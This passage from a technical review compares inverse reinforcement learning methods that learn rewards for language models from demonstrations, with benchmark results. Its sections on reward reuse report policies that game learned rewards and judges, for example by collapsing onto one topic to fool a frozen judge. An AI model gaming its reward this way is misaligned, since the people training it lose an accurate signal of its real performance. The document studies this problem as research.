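Most other recent methods avoid the weights by treating the current policy as if it were already optimal for the current reward. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, stay closest to maximum likelihood. They alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a separate reward model, which raises the reward of demonstrations relative to the policy's own responses. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. The optimal policy for a reward r is then

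π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where y is a response and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the relative entropy model of Boularias and colleagues, with the reference model as the baseline.

A reference model is a particularly useful baseline for text. If only 10 of 100,000 tokens make sense at some step, then under a uniform baseline their reward must be about 9.2 higher than the others' for them to receive even half of the probability. The policy almost never samples nonsense, so training on its samples can't give nonsense a low reward. A reference model already makes nonsense improbable. It would also make importance weights less extreme, because the logarithm of the weight becomes r/β - log(π/π_ref), which contains only the change in the policy's log-probability from the reference, not the full log-probability.

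Cai and colleagues start from the same formula but use an adversarial critic. The critic is given an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question and either picks the one it classifies as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for a correct choice, the policy is rewarded when its answer is chosen as the expert's, and both get a partial reward for a tie. The same network serves as critic and policy. Comparing two answers keeps the task meaningful when the policy is nearly as good as the expert, whereas a critic given one answer at a time would have to guess. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 41.3% to 36.9% without the paired comparison and to 35.4% without a store of past answers for training the critic.

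*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) follows AIRL more closely. A classifier scores individual tokens, and its log-odds become the reward. But unlike AIRL's, the classifier's formula doesn't include the policy's probability, so AIRL's argument for recovering a reward doesn't apply. To keep the classifier from merely recognising the expert's style, Fanconi and colleagues label policy solutions as good if their final answer matches the expert's, and add expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad examples. When the expert's answer is right, comparing final answers is equivalent to using an answer checker.

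In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) train a separate language model, the judge, to estimate the probability that an answer comes from the reference set. The policy's reward is this probability. They skip judge updates when the judge becomes too accurate, so that the rewards still give the policy something to learn from.

| Method | Importance weights | Source of the reward | Separate reward model | Uses final answers as labels |
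|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Yes | Weighted likelihood gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng, Liu and colleagues | No | Unweighted likelihood gradient | Yes | No |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Adversarial comparison of pairs | No, shared with the policy | No |
| Fanconi and colleagues | No | Adversarial token classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Bou and colleagues | No | Adversarial judge of answers | Yes | No |
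| Wulfmeier and colleagues, offline | Not needed | Implied by the policy | No | No |

The methods without weights can perform well. On Countdown, where the model must combine four integers to make 24, Cai and colleagues reached 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. On DeepMath, with a 7-billion-parameter model, they reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2% with the checker. Bou and colleagues did slightly better than training with a checker on multiplication and a coding version of Countdown, and clearly better on a chemistry task. Their best results on the last two tasks came from using a judge with 32 billion parameters. None of these comparisons includes a weighted version of the same method, so they don't show whether weights would help.

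### Whether the reward survives further training

The pouring experiment in guided cost learning showed that a reward can work during joint training and then fail when a new policy optimises it. In a similar test, Wu and colleagues froze the reward they had learned with Qwen3-4B-Base and used it to train a fresh copy of the same model on different maths problems, without checking answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with answer checks. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a learned reward can be reused. However, they had already used answer checks to train the reward, and they had to add a penalty for badly formatted answers to prevent reward hacking. The new policy also started from the same base model, so the test doesn't show that the reward transfers to a different one.

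Fanconi and colleagues tested transfer between models, but only for choosing among finished solutions. They used rewards learned with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B to pick the best of 16 solutions from Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy was 1.9 to 13.0 points higher than with a random choice in all 18 combinations of reward and task. Selecting from 16 solutions puts much less optimization pressure on a reward than training does, because training lets the policy search for unusual text that the reward overrates.

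When every token received its own reward during training, the learned reward could keep rising while accuracy did not. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B reached 85.8% accuracy when only the last token had its own score and 38.4% when every token did. The token-level reward was still useful for selection, which raised the 38.4% to 55.7%.

Experiments by Bou and colleagues suggest why a frozen reward is risky. They trained a policy to write biomedical abstracts that a frozen model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would mistake for real ones. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. That judge had not learned from the demonstrations, so this is evidence about frozen judges in general, not about rewards from inverse reinforcement learning. With their own judge, which kept learning, the abstracts stayed diverse. But in a later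 experiment on grant proposals, the policy repeatedly found ways to fool the current judge before it learned to detect them. A judge frozen at one of those moments would probably have been easy to exploit.

### The case for fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning can be clearly better when the answer is short and the model can produce it directly. Bou and colleagues trained models to convert SMILES strings, a text notation for molecules, into chemical formulas. Fine-tuning reached 94.5%, compared with 81.6% for their best judge and 67.9% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. But on multiplying four-digit numbers, fine-tuning reached only 0.5%, compared with 94.9% for their method. The demonstrations contained only the products, which a model can rarely find without intermediate steps.

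When the demonstrations include reasoning, inverse reinforcement learning and fine-tuning give closer results. Fanconi and colleagues' method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, if we count the best of its three reward versions for each combination. Fine-tuning won the other two, both with Llama 3.1 8B, by 3.9 points on a general science test and 1.9 on a medical one.

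Some of the fine-tuning baselines also look weak. In rePIRL's comparison, cloning lowered the 3B model's maths score from 28.4 to 20.6, and fine-tuning before RLOO gave a worse result than RLOO alone. In *Escaping the Verifier*, the 7B model's score on DeepMath fell from 44.2% to 42.3% after fine-tuning on answers. A method that does worse than no training is easy to beat, so these results are weak evidence of how well carefully tuned imitation would do. However, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports that a reward learned from a few features of each response also improved models that had already been fine-tuned.

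Preference data have a different advantage, which is that they remove the partition function. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

1/(1 + exp(r(x, y′) - r(x, y)))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Under this model, someone with θ = 1.43 would prefer route A to route B 81% of the time, however many other routes crossed the field. Learning from such comparisons requires no sampling policy or importance weights, but people have to make the comparisons.

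Comparisons can also cover behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) argues that demonstrations alone can't reveal precise preferences, especially in safety-related tasks where the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions matters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues report that their reward, learned only from demonstrations, could predict human preferences in held-out data, and that their policies compared well with fine-tuning. But they compared their policies with other methods that use only demonstrations, so it remains unclear whether human comparisons would have produced better policies. No demonstration in the field took route D, but people could be asked to compare it with route C, which would provide evidence about how bad D is.
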